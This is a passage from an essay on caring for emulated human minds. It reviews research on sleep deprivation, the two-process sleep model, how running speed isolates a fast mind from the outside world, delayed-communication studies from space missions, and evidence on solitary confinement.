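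Distress in the first weeks is harder to interpret. In Bruno and colleagues' survey, unhappiness was more common among people who had been locked in for a shorter time. The researchers think well-being may take up to a year to settle, so they argue that doctors should not act on a request to die before then. An operator has less excuse to wait, because it can change a virtual body the same day, while doctors can't give a locked-in patient a new one.

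## Providing sleep

A faithful copy of a brain will probably need sleep, as the original did, though an operator might overlook this because computers don't tire. If it does, running it continuously could cause serious harm within minutes. At 1,000 times normal speed, an emulated person reaches five days without sleep in just over seven minutes of outside time, and many biological people show signs of psychosis after five days awake.

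### What happens to people who stay awake

Researchers now consider it unethical to keep volunteers awake for more than two days, so the evidence on longer periods is old. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies in which 760 healthy people went without sleep for one to eleven nights. In 20 of the studies, participants had distorted perceptions or hallucinations. The exception was a study of hospital interns, who slept briefly during a 32-hour shift and may not have wanted to admit to symptoms.

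The symptoms appeared in much the same order across the studies. Within 24 to 48 hours, people became anxious and irritable, felt detached from themselves, and saw objects change size or shape. Complex hallucinations and jumbled thinking followed at 48 to 90 hours, and delusions after 72 hours. Around the fifth day, people tended to worsen suddenly, with persistent hallucinations, aggression and firmly held delusions.

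How often this happens is less clear. In the largest study, only 11% of 350 soldiers who stayed awake for 112 hours had perceptual changes, while in several small studies everyone did. Fewer than half of the research teams used validated questionnaires, so some teams probably missed mild cases. Suggestion may also have played a part, since all 12 participants in one study hallucinated a hat. But Randy Gardner also felt a tight band around his head, in an experiment with no other participants to influence him.

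Gardner, a 17-year-old from San Diego, stayed awake for 264 hours, or 11 days, for a science fair project that ended in January 1964. Two fellow students tested him every six hours. *Neurological Findings After Prolonged Sleep Deprivation* describes his symptoms and recovery. It was written by Ross, a navy doctor who examined him near the end. Gardner had trouble focusing his eyes on the second day and was unsteady on the third. On the fourth he mistook a street sign for a person and briefly believed he was a great football player. Later he slurred his speech and left sentences unfinished. When Ross asked him to count down from 100 by sevens, he stopped at 65 because he couldn't remember what he was doing. In the last two days he suspected a radio host of trying to make him look foolish. He then slept for 14¾ hours. Ten days later he was almost normal, and Ross found nothing wrong at six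 weeks or at seven months.

Experts disagree about this case. The sleep researcher William Dement, who watched Gardner for the last three days and lost to him at pinball, said that the 264 hours "did not cause any psychiatric problems whatsoever", according to Guinness World Records' *What’s the limit to how long a human can stay awake?*. Psychiatric Times' *sleep deprivation psychosis and mental efficiency* dismisses this as folklore and points to the symptoms that Ross recorded. Dement's own 1965 paper with Gulevich and Johnson, *Psychiatric and EEG Observations on a Case of Prolonged (264 Hours) Wakefulness*, takes a middle position, reporting changes in behaviour but no psychosis. Gardner was clearly impaired and had a few passing delusions, but he stayed in touch with reality. Pinball was a poor test because his attention failed mainly on longer tasks. An operator who checked on a sleepless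 emulated person with a game and a chat could easily make the same mistake as Dement.

Ross suggests that a psychiatric or neurological history may partly explain why others fared worse, since four of the five people he could find who had previously stayed awake for 120 hours or more had one. *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues, 2004) found that even among healthy people, some are consistently more impaired by sleep loss than others, so one emulated person's stamina is a poor guide to another's.

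Nobody knows exactly why sleep loss has these effects. Waters and colleagues suggest possible causes, including disturbed acetylcholine and dopamine signalling and damage inside the neurons. The signalling problems would carry over to a faithful emulation, but the damage would occur only if the software simulated it. Ross cites dogs that died after 9 to 17 days awake, with degenerating cells in the cortex. An emulated person might avoid this degeneration and death but still become psychotic.

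### Two weeks of short nights

An operator is more likely to shorten someone's sleep than to eliminate it. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 48 healthy adults in a sleep laboratory to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, or to three nights without sleep. The people who had four or six hours in bed got steadily worse at every mental task tested. By the end, their deficits matched those of people who had missed up to two nights of sleep.

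They were largely unaware of this. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then barely changed, and did not reliably distinguish the four-hour group from the six-hour group. An emulated person who says that six hours is enough may therefore be mistaken, even if sincere.

Lapses of attention rose almost in proportion to the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone with six hours in bed is awake for at least 18 hours, which exceeds that limit by at least 2.2 hours a day, or about 30 hours over two weeks. On this rule, after two weeks that person lapses about as often as someone awake for 46 hours straight.

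### How sleepiness builds up

Sleep researchers usually describe sleepiness with the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. The first process is sleep pressure, which rises while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. The second is the daily rhythm of the body clock. If sleep pressure H lies between 0 and 1, and H₀ is its value at the start, then after t hours:

awake: H = 1 − (1 − H₀)e^(−t/18.2)

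asleep: H = H₀e^(−t/4.2)

The numbers 18.2 and 4.2 are time constants in hours. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* notes that the estimates come from a study of eight people.

In this model, someone who always sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.09 and goes to bed with 0.62. If they miss a night and stay up until the next bedtime, the pressure reaches 0.90 after 40 hours awake. Eight hours of sleep brings it down to 0.13, and nine and a half hours brings it back to 0.09, so the model predicts that one long night makes up for a missed one.

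Sleep pressure also levels off, so missing a second night raises it only from 0.90 to 0.97. This fits Gulevich and colleagues' finding that Gardner's deepest sleep increased no more on his recovery nights than other people's had after 100 hours awake. His REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, increased a great deal, but the pressure equations don't describe that stage.

The body clock explains why people often feel better the evening after a missed night. One version of the model sets sleepiness at H − 0.133x, where x, the clock's signal, swings between about −1 and 1 each day. If x is lowest at 5 a.m. and highest at 8 p.m., sleepiness after a missed night is 0.86 at 5 a.m., after 22 hours awake, but only 0.75 at 8 p.m., after 37 hours. The person feels better without having recovered, so testers should compare results from the same hour of the person's day. Light sets the clock,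 so the virtual world also needs a daily cycle of light and dark.

*Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) compares the model with 40 years of experiments. Researchers estimate sleep pressure from slow waves, the large electrical waves of deep sleep. Dijk's own measurements suggest that sleep pressure falls during sleep with a time constant nearer 2.5 hours than 4.2, and that slow waves stop declining well before the night ends. After several short nights, slow waves return to normal in one night, but some mental abilities take several days to recover. Sleep pressure is therefore a better guide to how deeply someone will sleep than to how fit they are for work.

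### Which reasons for sleep apply to an emulation

Sleep may help maintain the physical brain by clearing waste and restoring energy. An emulated brain can probably do without these functions, because it runs on electricity and makes no waste unless someone simulates it. But builders should be careful about leaving out the chemistry involved. Adenosine, a by-product of energy use, also acts as a signal, and *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* describes evidence that it helps trigger the weakening of synapses during sleep. A builder who omitted adenosine because an emulation never runs short of energy might disable something the person needs.

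Other functions of sleep concern learning, and an emulated person probably inherits them. One is memory consolidation, in which groups of neurons that were active while awake fire again in sleep and the memory becomes more stable. Without it, an emulated person might not retain what they learned during the day.

Another is synaptic rescaling. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed that learning strengthens synapses during the day and that deep sleep weakens them again, which saves energy and keeps the brain's activity stable. *From macro to micro* quotes their summary that "sleep is the price we have to pay for plasticity". An emulation doesn't need to save energy, but it does need stable activity. The neuron described earlier receives 100 units of excitation and 90 of inhibition, which leaves a net drive of 10. If each day's learning made excitation 1% stronger and nothing undid it, the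 net drive would double within ten days.

Recent work links learning and tiredness more directly. Iino and Shi (2025), in *Frontal synaptic plasticity*, describe a 2024 study in which Sawada's team used a drug-triggered protein to strengthen synapses in the frontal cortex of mice. The mice then slept longer and had stronger slow waves. Strengthening synapses in the visual cortex had no such effect. When the team blocked an enzyme needed to strengthen synapses, staying awake no longer led to stronger slow waves in later sleep.

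The same team also simulated a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The network stayed active when its excitatory connections were moderately strong, but with stronger ones it switched back and forth between activity and silence, as the cortex does in deep sleep. A builder who gives an emulation realistic learning might therefore make it sleepy unintentionally. The only sure way to avoid this would be to freeze the synapses, which would prevent the person from forming lasting memories. Iino and Shi caution that the effect in mice was modest and that other mechanisms probably contribute.

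An emulation could also include what makes a person tired but lack what lets them sleep. Neuromodulators such as noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine help switch the brain between waking and sleeping. Leaving them out might produce a person with incurable insomnia, so builders should show that a model can fall asleep and wake up normally before anyone runs it for a whole subjective day.

### The case against synaptic rescaling

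Tononi and Cirelli's hypothesis has good evidence. In one microscopy study, about 80% of cortical synapses shrank during sleep. But each kind of evidence has limits. *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density* points out that counting spines, the tiny bumps on neurons where many synapses sit, may not show how well the connections work. Researchers also disagree about whether deep sleep or REM sleep does the rescaling. Dijk asks what the remaining hours of sleep are for if slow waves reflect synaptic strength and stop declining after a few hours.

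Kinoshita, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle*, challenge the idea that sleep weakens synapses. They simulated neurons with firing patterns based on recordings from sleeping and waking animals, and tried 1,000 versions of each of four learning rules. Under the ordinary rules, in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connection, sleep-like firing left synapses stronger than waking-like firing did. Under reversed rules, which also exist in the mammalian cortex, sleep-like firing left them weaker. The results also depended on the average firing rate.

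Both sides of this dispute think sleep affects synapses, so the dispute gives an operator no reason to let people skip sleep. It does matter to builders, because whether a night's sleep stabilises an emulated brain may depend on the learning rules they chose. With the wrong rules, sleep could make the imbalance worse. Builders can check their rules by simulating a patch of cortex for several days and nights and seeing whether its synapses and firing rates stay within the range found in living tissue.

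### Ways to rest an emulated person

| Choice | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sleep | Everything sleep does, including functions nobody has discovered | A third of the running time |
| Sleep at a faster speed | The same, if the virtual body and surroundings speed up too | Some of the staff's time to react to a fault |
| Restarting from a rested saved state | A fresh, alert person | Everything the person did and learned since the save |
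| Adjusting sleep chemistry | The day's memories and more waking hours | Possibly the work sleep does on synapses and memory |

Running sleep faster is the most attractive way to save time. Someone who normally runs at the speed of a living brain could sleep at ten times that speed and finish an eight-hour night in 48 minutes. They would still experience a full night, because every part of the brain would speed up together. This requires spare computing power, and the operator must not get it by switching to a cruder model overnight, since the benefits of sleep may depend on the fine detail.

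Restarting an emulation from a saved state replaces the person who did the day's work with someone who never did it, so the person who worked gets no rest. Pausing doesn't help either, because the person resumes exactly as tired as before.

Adjusting the chemistry is the riskiest choice. A simulated stimulant might remove the feeling of sleepiness but leave the impairment, since people on short nights can be badly impaired without feeling very sleepy. Builders could instead weaken the synapses directly, but sleep appears to spare the stronger ones, so scaling every synapse down by the same percentage might blur important memories along with trivial ones. Badly adjusted synapses might also make a person more fearful. In the network model described in *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories*, weakening some synapses in the amygdala during sleep keeps fear learning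 useful, and sleep loss makes a living person's amygdala more reactive.

Keeping only the deepest part of the night wouldn't be safe either. In several laboratories, sounds that suppressed slow waves without waking people left them sleepier, less cheerful and less precise the next day, so slow waves matter. But Dijk also reports that after seven nights of six hours in bed, people's slow waves were only about 6% stronger while their performance kept getting worse, so something in the hours they lost must have mattered too.

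At 1,000 times normal speed, none of these shortcuts saves much. Eight hours of sleep takes 29 seconds of outside time. A month of work with normal sleep takes about 43 minutes, compared with 29 if a person could work that long without sleep. The saving would add up over years, because sleep still takes a third of the computing time. But adding 14 minutes to a month's work is worthwhile to avoid psychosis. An operator should provide normal sleep and, if time is short, run it faster.

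### Signs of too little sleep

The first signs of sleep loss are likely to be blurred or double vision, irritability and unusual anxiety. Later, objects may seem to move or change size, and the person may feel that their body is the wrong shape and lose track of time. The early visual symptoms resemble those of people with eye disease, so they could also come from poor visual input. If the symptoms disappear after a full night's sleep in the same surroundings, lack of sleep was probably the cause.

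Operators can't rely on the person to report any of this. People who stay awake for days tend to question their hallucinations at first and later accept them as real. Psychiatric Times describes microsleeps, in which the brain falls asleep for ten seconds to a minute, often without the person realising it. Gardner denied seeing double even when Ross could see that his eyes weren't moving together. Another man denied all his bizarre behaviour for four days after he had returned to normal sleep.

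It is better to measure alertness every subjective day with a long, dull attention test, given at the same hour, and to compare the results with the original's. Operators can also read slow waves directly from the emulated brain. Dijk found that the strength of these waves varies more between people than it changes with sleep loss, so a single reading can't be interpreted without the person's own baseline. Before the scan, the original should sleep in a laboratory on a normal night and again after the missed night that the baseline tests already include. In biological people, slow waves rise to about 140% of normal after some 40 hours awake. If an emulated person's stay at 100% after the same time awake, the model is missing part of what makes people need sleep, and the person's lack of sleepiness doesn't show that they are well.

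If the person can't sleep, the software may be at fault, but biological people also often sleep badly when they are worried or sealed in with a crew. The operator should slow the emulation down while staff look for the cause.

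## Choosing the running speed

Running speed makes no difference to anything that happens entirely inside the emulation. The rule for a brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), has no term for how long the computer takes to calculate it. If the software runs the brain, virtual body and virtual world at the same pace, the person can't tell 1,000× from normal speed. They still need a night's sleep after each day of their own time, whether that day takes 24 hours or 86 seconds in the outside world.

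Before waking the person, operators can check that every component runs at the same relative speed. They run the sleeping model at two speeds with the same input and the same random noise, and the results should be identical. If they differ, some component is running on a separate clock. At 1,000×, a virtual sun tied to an outside clock would make each night last 500 days for the person, and a heart that beat once per outside second would beat once every 16.7 minutes.

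Emulated people notice a speedup only through contact with something slower, such as a biological friend, a laboratory or a website. The table shows how long a wait for something in the outside world feels at four speeds.

| Outside time | At 10× | At 100× | At 1,000× | At 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 16.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 16.7 hours | 6.9 days |
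| 1 hour | 10 hours | 4.2 days | 42 days | 1.1 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years | 27 years |

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 Oxford report, later described what a mind running at 10,000× would see, in a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. A friend drops a teacup, and the fast mind has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup lands. Bostrom says the fall would last several hours, but a cup dropped from one metre falls for 0.45 seconds, which is an hour and a quarter at 10,000×.

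Nobody could live comfortably in a physical world that slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes the two partial remedies Bostrom suggests, a tiny body or a virtual world. Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that a mind running at 1,000× would most easily control a robot body about a millimetre tall. Most fast people would therefore live in virtual worlds and deal with the physical one mainly through messages.

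### Dangers that arrive in minutes

At 1,000× human speed, an emulation left alone reaches 15 days, the limit that United Nations rules set for solitary confinement, in 21.6 minutes of real time. An emulation kept awake matches Randy Gardner's 11 days without sleep in 16 minutes. A sealed crew of emulations gets through 520 days, the length of the Mars-500 simulation in Moscow, in 12.5 hours.

At 1,000× speed, if a supervisor takes 15 seconds to read a message and press a button, the emulated person waits 4.2 subjective hours for the response. A 20-minute coffee break lasts two weeks for them. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* explains that space station crews rely on a large ground team that can help in real time, and that they can evacuate quite quickly. No biological person could give someone running at 1,000× that kind of protection. The operator needs automatic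 checks that run at the person's own speed and can slow or pause the emulation. During a pause, staff can take as long as they like to decide what to do.

### Waiting for an answer

If an emulated researcher running at 1,000× asks a biological colleague a question and the colleague replies ten minutes later, the researcher has waited 6.9 subjective days. A follow-up question that takes as long to answer means another week of waiting.

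Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* uses a sealed room from a Japanese cartoon, in which a year passes for each day outside, to examine the isolation of a mind running much faster than the outside world. Gwern calls the room a "super-supermax prison" and doubts that it would help most researchers. Without outsiders to argue with, they would pursue dead ends, make small but fatal mistakes and reinvent things that were standard in another field. A group would do better than one person, but its members could talk each other into the same error. A live connection to the outside would be of limited help, since a web page that loads in one second outside would take more than six minutes at 365×.

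Gwern thinks an emulated person could avoid most of this by contacting the outside world, switching to another task during a wait, or slowing down to normal speed. That is a good answer if the person really can slow down, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose the researcher's project needs 2,000 hours of her own work and 100 answers, one after another, each of which takes ten minutes. At a speedup of S, the project takes

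2,000/S + 16.7 outside hours

Under Amdahl's law, which Gwern also applies, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how soon the whole job ends. The researcher's project takes 18.7 hours at 1,000× and 16.9 hours at 10,000×, because 16.7 of those hours are waiting. If she stays at full speed during the waits, she experiences 1.9 years of waiting at 1,000× and 19 years at 10,000×. If she drops to normal speed for each wait, she experiences 16.7 hours of waiting and the project finishes just as soon. An operator should therefore slow people down whenever they are waiting for something and have nothing else they want to do.

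### What delayed contact does to people

Space agencies study delayed contact because radio signals can take many minutes to reach Mars. In one study aboard the International Space Station, three crew members and their ground teams carried out ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second delay, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. Mood fell during the delayed tasks, and the crew were frustrated when they needed to communicate quickly. A study of three people can't show how common or lasting these effects are. *Communication delays impact behavior and performance aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2017) reports that the astronauts criticised the limited number and type of tasks.

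People can adapt to a short delay in a practical task. Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, randomly assigned novices to learn stitching from a remote instructor, either in near real time or with a 4-second delay. The delayed group took longer to complete five stitches, but the difference had shrunk by the fifth, and their stitches were just as good. The delay also increased the instructors' mental workload.

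The best evidence on longer delays comes from SIRIUS-19, a simulated moon mission in which six people lived in sealed chambers in Moscow for 120 days. They could phone mission control normally during the first ten days and the last ten. In between, messages took five minutes each way. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports 320 calls in the first ten days and only 34 in the last ten, although the average call was still a little over two minutes long. The crew's video messages fell from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week near the end, and the crew mentioned problems and requests less often. Contact increased temporarily during a simulated moon landing.

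Supolkina and colleagues call this pattern detachment, and had also seen it in Mars-500. The Mars-500 crew found they could solve problems themselves, and told mission control less about what they needed. After a simulated loss of all communication, the crew and mission control increasingly based their decisions on guesses about each other, and trusted each other less. The SIRIUS crew, meanwhile, grew closer to one another.

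Neither mission had a comparison crew without a delay, so some of the decline may have happened because the crews had learned their routines and had fewer questions. But the delay can't directly explain why the SIRIUS crew phoned so little at the end, when calls were no longer delayed. Either they no longer needed mission control or they had lost the habit of calling. If an operator isolates someone by running them at high speed, the old relationship may not resume as soon as quick contact does.

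A five-minute delay each way, like the one between the SIRIUS crew and mission control, means at least ten minutes between a question and its answer. For an emulation running at 1,000×, ten minutes pass in 0.6 seconds of outside time. A biological friend who replied at ordinary conversational speed would seem roughly as distant to the emulation as mission control seemed to the crew, and a friend who stopped to think would seem more distant. A ten-second sentence would take the emulation 2.8 hours to hear.

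Writing to each other may work better than talking. In the simulated Mars fieldwork described in *Tactical Scientific Decision-Making during Crewed Astrobiology Mars Missions*, the planners scheduled each search for samples to last 30 minutes so that advice could arrive before the next stage. The scientists advising the crew were more frantic with a 5-minute delay each way than with a 15-minute one, apparently because they felt closer to the crew and kept trying to steer them. They had less influence with the longer delay. An emulated person running at high speed could send questions in batches and plan other work around the replies.

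### Growing apart

Sailors, polar crews and released prisoners come back to families who have aged as much as they have, but a fast-running emulation does not. An emulated woman who spends one outside day at 1,000× has lived 2.7 years since she last spoke to her brother, and he has had one night's sleep. He wants to carry on yesterday's conversation, which she may barely remember. After an outside month at this speed, she is 82 years older. Recordings of their earlier calls would help her prepare, since she has missed only a day of his life, but he couldn't catch up on almost three years of hers in an evening.

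If she slows down to see him, she loses touch with her colleagues who are still running at 1,000×. An hour's call lasts 42 days for them, and a weekend lasts five and a half years. They finish projects, make decisions and form friendships without her, which leaves her in much the same position as the sailor.

Hanson expects emulated people to gather at a few standard speeds. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that people who often talk to each other benefit from running at similar speeds, so those who deal with biological humans will stay near human speed. In *The Age of Em*, the typical speed is 1,000 times human speed, neighbouring standard speeds are about eightfold apart, and cities may divide into regions by speed. Someone who moved up one step would live about eight years for every year lived by a friend who stayed behind. Hanson also expects a class system in which faster people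 tend to be richer and hold the senior jobs. Someone who slowed down could therefore lose status as well as friends.

Distance also matters at these speeds. Hanson calculates that at 1,000×, virtual meetings work well only if the participants' computers are within 15 kilometres of each other, since a signal takes 0.1 subjective seconds to make the round trip. The futurist Keith Henson imagined that people running at a million times human speed would split into separate cultures, each in a sphere about 300 metres in radius. Hanson replied in *Henson On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, that past cultures stayed integrated even when messages took weeks.

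His reply works for two groups that live at the same speed, because each has plenty of news to send the other. It is much less reassuring about contact between emulated and biological people. At 1,000×, an emulated person would get one day's news from the biological world every 2.7 subjective years, however quickly the messages travel.

Hanson forecasts what a competitive economy would produce, which may not be good for the people in it. The Slate Star Codex reviewer illustrates the problem with a couple whose jobs require them to run at 10,000× and 100× human speed. A dinner that lasts an hour for the slower partner would last about four days for the faster one. In the story, the man runs a fast copy of the woman when he is lonely, which does not help the original woman.

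### Comparing schedules

The simplest choice is to stay near human speed, and the operator can set the limit by how often the person needs to hear from biological friends. If a friend calls every day, the emulated person hears from them once a subjective week at 7×, once a month at 30× and once a year at 365×. At 7×, the person still does a year's work in 52 outside days.

Bursts allow faster work without a permanently higher speed. An operator could run someone at 1,000× for a subjective week, which takes ten minutes, then pause them until a friend is free to talk that evening. If hardware costs are roughly proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, those ten minutes cost about as much as running the person at 7× all day. The Slate Star Codex reviewer suggests using bursts for holidays too, speeding a worker up 1,000 times for a week's leave so that the employer hardly notices the absence.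 Short bursts also limit the damage if the automatic checks fail, since a burst that ends after a subjective week can't leave anyone alone for 15 days.

But even with bursts, staying in touch limits how fast a person can live overall. An hour of live conversation takes an hour outside, so someone who wants an hour of it every subjective day can't live more than 24 subjective days per outside day, however fast the hardware is. At 1,000×, the other 23 hours of her day would take 83 seconds, so her friends would have to take turns on the phone all day and night. If she has only one friend, who is free for an hour each evening, and she wants to talk once every subjective week, she can live at most seven subjective days per outside day, the same as if she ran steadily at 7×.

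If a whole community runs at one speed, its members have company, because they can talk normally and keep up with one another. But they may drift away from everyone else together. The SIRIUS crew became more cohesive as they told mission control less, and a fast community might do the same for centuries of its own time within a few months outside, while each member feels well and has friends. This is a serious drawback for people whose job is to act on behalf of biological humans.

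The operator could reduce the drift by slowing the whole community down together at regular intervals, so that nobody has to choose between relatives outside and colleagues inside. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky borrows Hanson's related idea of speeding up or slowing down whole teams so that each finishes its part of a project on time. These schedules should also leave time for contact with the outside world. For the first emulated person, who would have no emulated community, the safest choice is a speed close to normal, with occasional faster bursts lasting a subjective day or two.

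Staff can look for estrangement by counting how often the person gets in touch, asks for something or mentions a problem, much as the Moscow researchers did. A drop may only mean the person has become more competent, so staff can compare their messages with the software's fault log. Someone who no longer reports faults that clearly affected them may have given up on outside help. Other warning signs are guessing what outside colleagues want instead of asking, and repeatedly turning down chances to slow down for a call. The original's phone records from before the scan would show how often they used to call the same people.

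## Avoiding solitary confinement

An emulated person who runs at an ordinary pace with nobody to talk to is just as isolated as one cut off by a difference in speed. Most of what researchers know about long, unchosen isolation comes from prisons. The National Institute of Justice's *Restrictive Housing in the U.S.* describes solitary confinement as 22 to 24 hours a day in a small cell, with minimal contact with others. In a 2014 survey, 34 American prison systems reported about 66,000 people in some form of separate housing.

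### What isolated prisoners report

In August 1979, guards at Walpole state prison in Massachusetts shut the solid steel outer doors on some of the solitary cells, whose occupants had until then been able to talk to their neighbours. They also took away the men's radios, televisions and all reading matter except Bibles. Fifteen of the men sued. Grassian and another psychiatrist interviewed 14 of them, who had been in isolation for a median of two months, and Grassian (1983) describes the findings in *Psychopathological Effects of Solitary Confinement*.

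Eleven men had become painfully sensitive to things like the sound of water in a pipe or the smell of meat. Ten had severe anxiety about nothing in particular, and eight of these also had panic attacks. Eight had trouble with thinking, concentration or memory. Seven had distorted perceptions, heard voices or felt that things weren't real. Six believed that others were persecuting them. Five lost control of their impulses, and three of these injured themselves. State law gave the men at least 24 hours out of closed-door isolation every 15 days, and all of them said their symptoms eased quickly during these breaks, usually within hours. Grassian proposed that the symptoms formed a distinct syndrome.

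The men were suing, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, and there was no comparison group. Grassian says they tended to play their symptoms down, often starting with remarks like "Solitary doesn't bother me", and described panic or confusion only after persistent questioning. He may be right, but persistent questioning can also produce symptoms. He found some independent support in 37 German articles from 1854 to 1909, which described hundreds of psychoses among prisoners. More than half of this literature attributed the psychoses to solitary confinement, and the doctors often saw prisoners recover quickly when it ended.

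One man in solitary confinement heard whispers and tried to check whether they were real by asking the prisoner in the next cell, who sometimes heard things that he didn't. "I know one of us is crazy, but which one?" he said. Most people check their perceptions many times a day without noticing, by glancing at someone else's face. An emulated person alone in a virtual world would have nobody to check with.

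Haney (2003) reports a larger study of 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay in California. Of these, 91% reported anxiety, 88% recurring intrusive thoughts, 86% oversensitivity to stimuli, 83% social withdrawal and 41% hallucinations. Only 19% reported tingling sensations, which Haney asked about as a control, so the men weren't just saying yes to everything.

Because the men were selected at random, these figures fairly represent the unit, but nobody had interviewed the men before they went in. Haney compared them with 31 prisoners in protective custody, whom another team had studied. Across 18 symptoms, the Pelican Bay rates averaged 14.5 percentage points higher. Solitary Watch (2026), a campaign group, cites this gap as a sign that more intense isolation does more harm, but the two samples came from different prisons and had different interviewers. Of the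 prisoners in protective custody, 84% were also anxious, though many had asked to be there.

### The Colorado study

O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues (2010), in *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation*, tried to supply the missing measurements of prisoners' mental state before isolation. They expected isolation to make prisoners' mental health worse, especially among those who were already mentally ill. They followed men whom Colorado had sent to long-term isolation and men who had faced similar hearings, or were at similar risk, but remained in ordinary prisons. They divided each group into men with and without mental illness, and added a fifth group from a psychiatric prison. Of the 302 men approached, 270 took part and filled in questionnaires about every three months for a year.

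The isolated men had more symptoms than the general public, but they already had them at the start, as did most of the comparison groups. All the groups improved, mostly between the first two tests, and then stayed about the same. Overall, 20% of the men improved and 7% got worse.

The Colorado study caused a dispute. Solitary Watch's *Controversial Colorado Study Shows Prisoners "Improve" in Solitary Confinement* quotes Grassian dismissing it as "garbage in, garbage out" and Jamie Fellner, a Human Rights Watch lawyer on the study's advisory board, defending it as "a serious piece of research". O'Keefe later answered the critics in *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* and accepted some of their points.

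The most damaging objection concerns the timing of the first test. By then the men had already spent an average of 30 days in segregation, and Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020) note in *Shedding Light on "the Hole"* that the comparison prisoners had also waited for their hearings in punishment cells. If isolation does most of its harm in the first weeks, the study's baseline already included that harm for both groups. Waiting for a verdict is also stressful, so the men would probably have improved somewhat afterwards wherever they were sent.

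During the year, some isolated men also returned to ordinary prisons and some comparison men went into isolation, which would have made the groups look more alike. O'Keefe replies that nothing better was feasible without assigning men to isolation at random.

Critics also said that prisoners hide their symptoms on paper tests. O'Keefe points out that these men reported far more distress than the public did and answered consistently. That deals with deliberate concealment, but not with Haney's observation that some prisoners deteriorate without noticing. O'Keefe concedes that the officers' and clinicians' ratings, which might have caught this, were too incomplete to be very useful.

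Human Rights Watch (2011) objected that many participants already had symptoms, and that the study excluded men who couldn't read. O'Keefe says this exclusion affected only 2% of prisoners. Colorado's isolated prisoners could earn televisions and extra family visits, and she warns against applying the results to harsher prisons.

The study is good evidence that most men who have got through the first month in a unit like this do not get steadily worse over another year there. Its evidence about the first month is poor, and that month matters most to an operator about to leave someone alone for the first time.

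Stable scores can also hide harm. In a Danish study that Luigi and colleagues reviewed, prisoners held in solitary while awaiting trial stayed depressed over three months, but those not in solitary improved. An emulated person will probably wake up frightened and grieving and should then get better, so the operator has reason to worry if the scores stay flat for three months.

### Isolation, or the people who end up in it

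Prisons don't choose people for isolation at random. The National Institute of Justice cites research that found serious mental illness in 45% of prisoners in Washington state's highest-security units, and similar work that found it in about 13% of ordinary prisoners. If mentally ill prisoners scored one standard deviation worse than others on a symptom scale, the difference in rates alone would make the isolated group's average about 0.3 standard deviations worse, even if isolation harmed nobody.

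Luigi and colleagues combined five studies of 4,517 prisoners and found that psychological symptoms were 0.45 standard deviations worse in isolated prisoners than in others (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61). The average isolated prisoner had more symptoms than about 67% of the comparison group. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations for mood symptoms, 0.38 for hostility and 0.35 for psychotic symptoms.

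They argue that existing illness doesn't explain all of this, because the difference rose to 0.51 when they left out a study in which every prisoner was mentally ill. This isn't convincing, because if existing illness were the cause, the gap should be smaller where both groups are ill, and removing that study should raise the average. Their better evidence comes from studies that adjusted for mental health history, two of which found that isolated prisoners were 1.56 and 6.89 times as likely to harm themselves.

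Deaths after release are harder to dispute than symptom scores. Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release*, followed 229,274 people who left North Carolina prisons between 2000 and 2015. Those who had spent any time in isolation were 24% more likely to die within a year than those who had not, and 78% more likely to die by suicide. The figures are adjusted for criminal history, time served and whether the person had needed mental health treatment, but not for every trait that gets prisoners into trouble. Some of these traits, such as recklessness, might also explain some of the deaths.

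A Danish study of 13,776 people found that those who had been in solitary were 2.34 times as likely to die of unnatural causes within five years. Luigi and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the study adjusted for mental illness. When they pooled it with one other study, the increase in deaths was no longer statistically significant, but two studies are too few to conclude much from this.

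Haney (2018), in *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement*, argues that the findings have been strikingly consistent since the early nineteenth century. That consistency is weaker evidence if most of the studies share the same selection problem. Because earlier results were mixed, *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) re-examined whether prisons isolate mentally ill people more often and whether isolation then harms them.

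Isolation probably harms prisoners, by an average amount that is uncertain but not huge. The estimate of 0.45 standard deviations is a poor guide for an emulated person for two reasons. It measures the harm that isolation adds to imprisonment, and someone used to a free life has more to lose. It is also an average, and well below the smallest change that the best baseline questionnaire can detect in one person, which is about one standard deviation.

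### What makes isolation harmful

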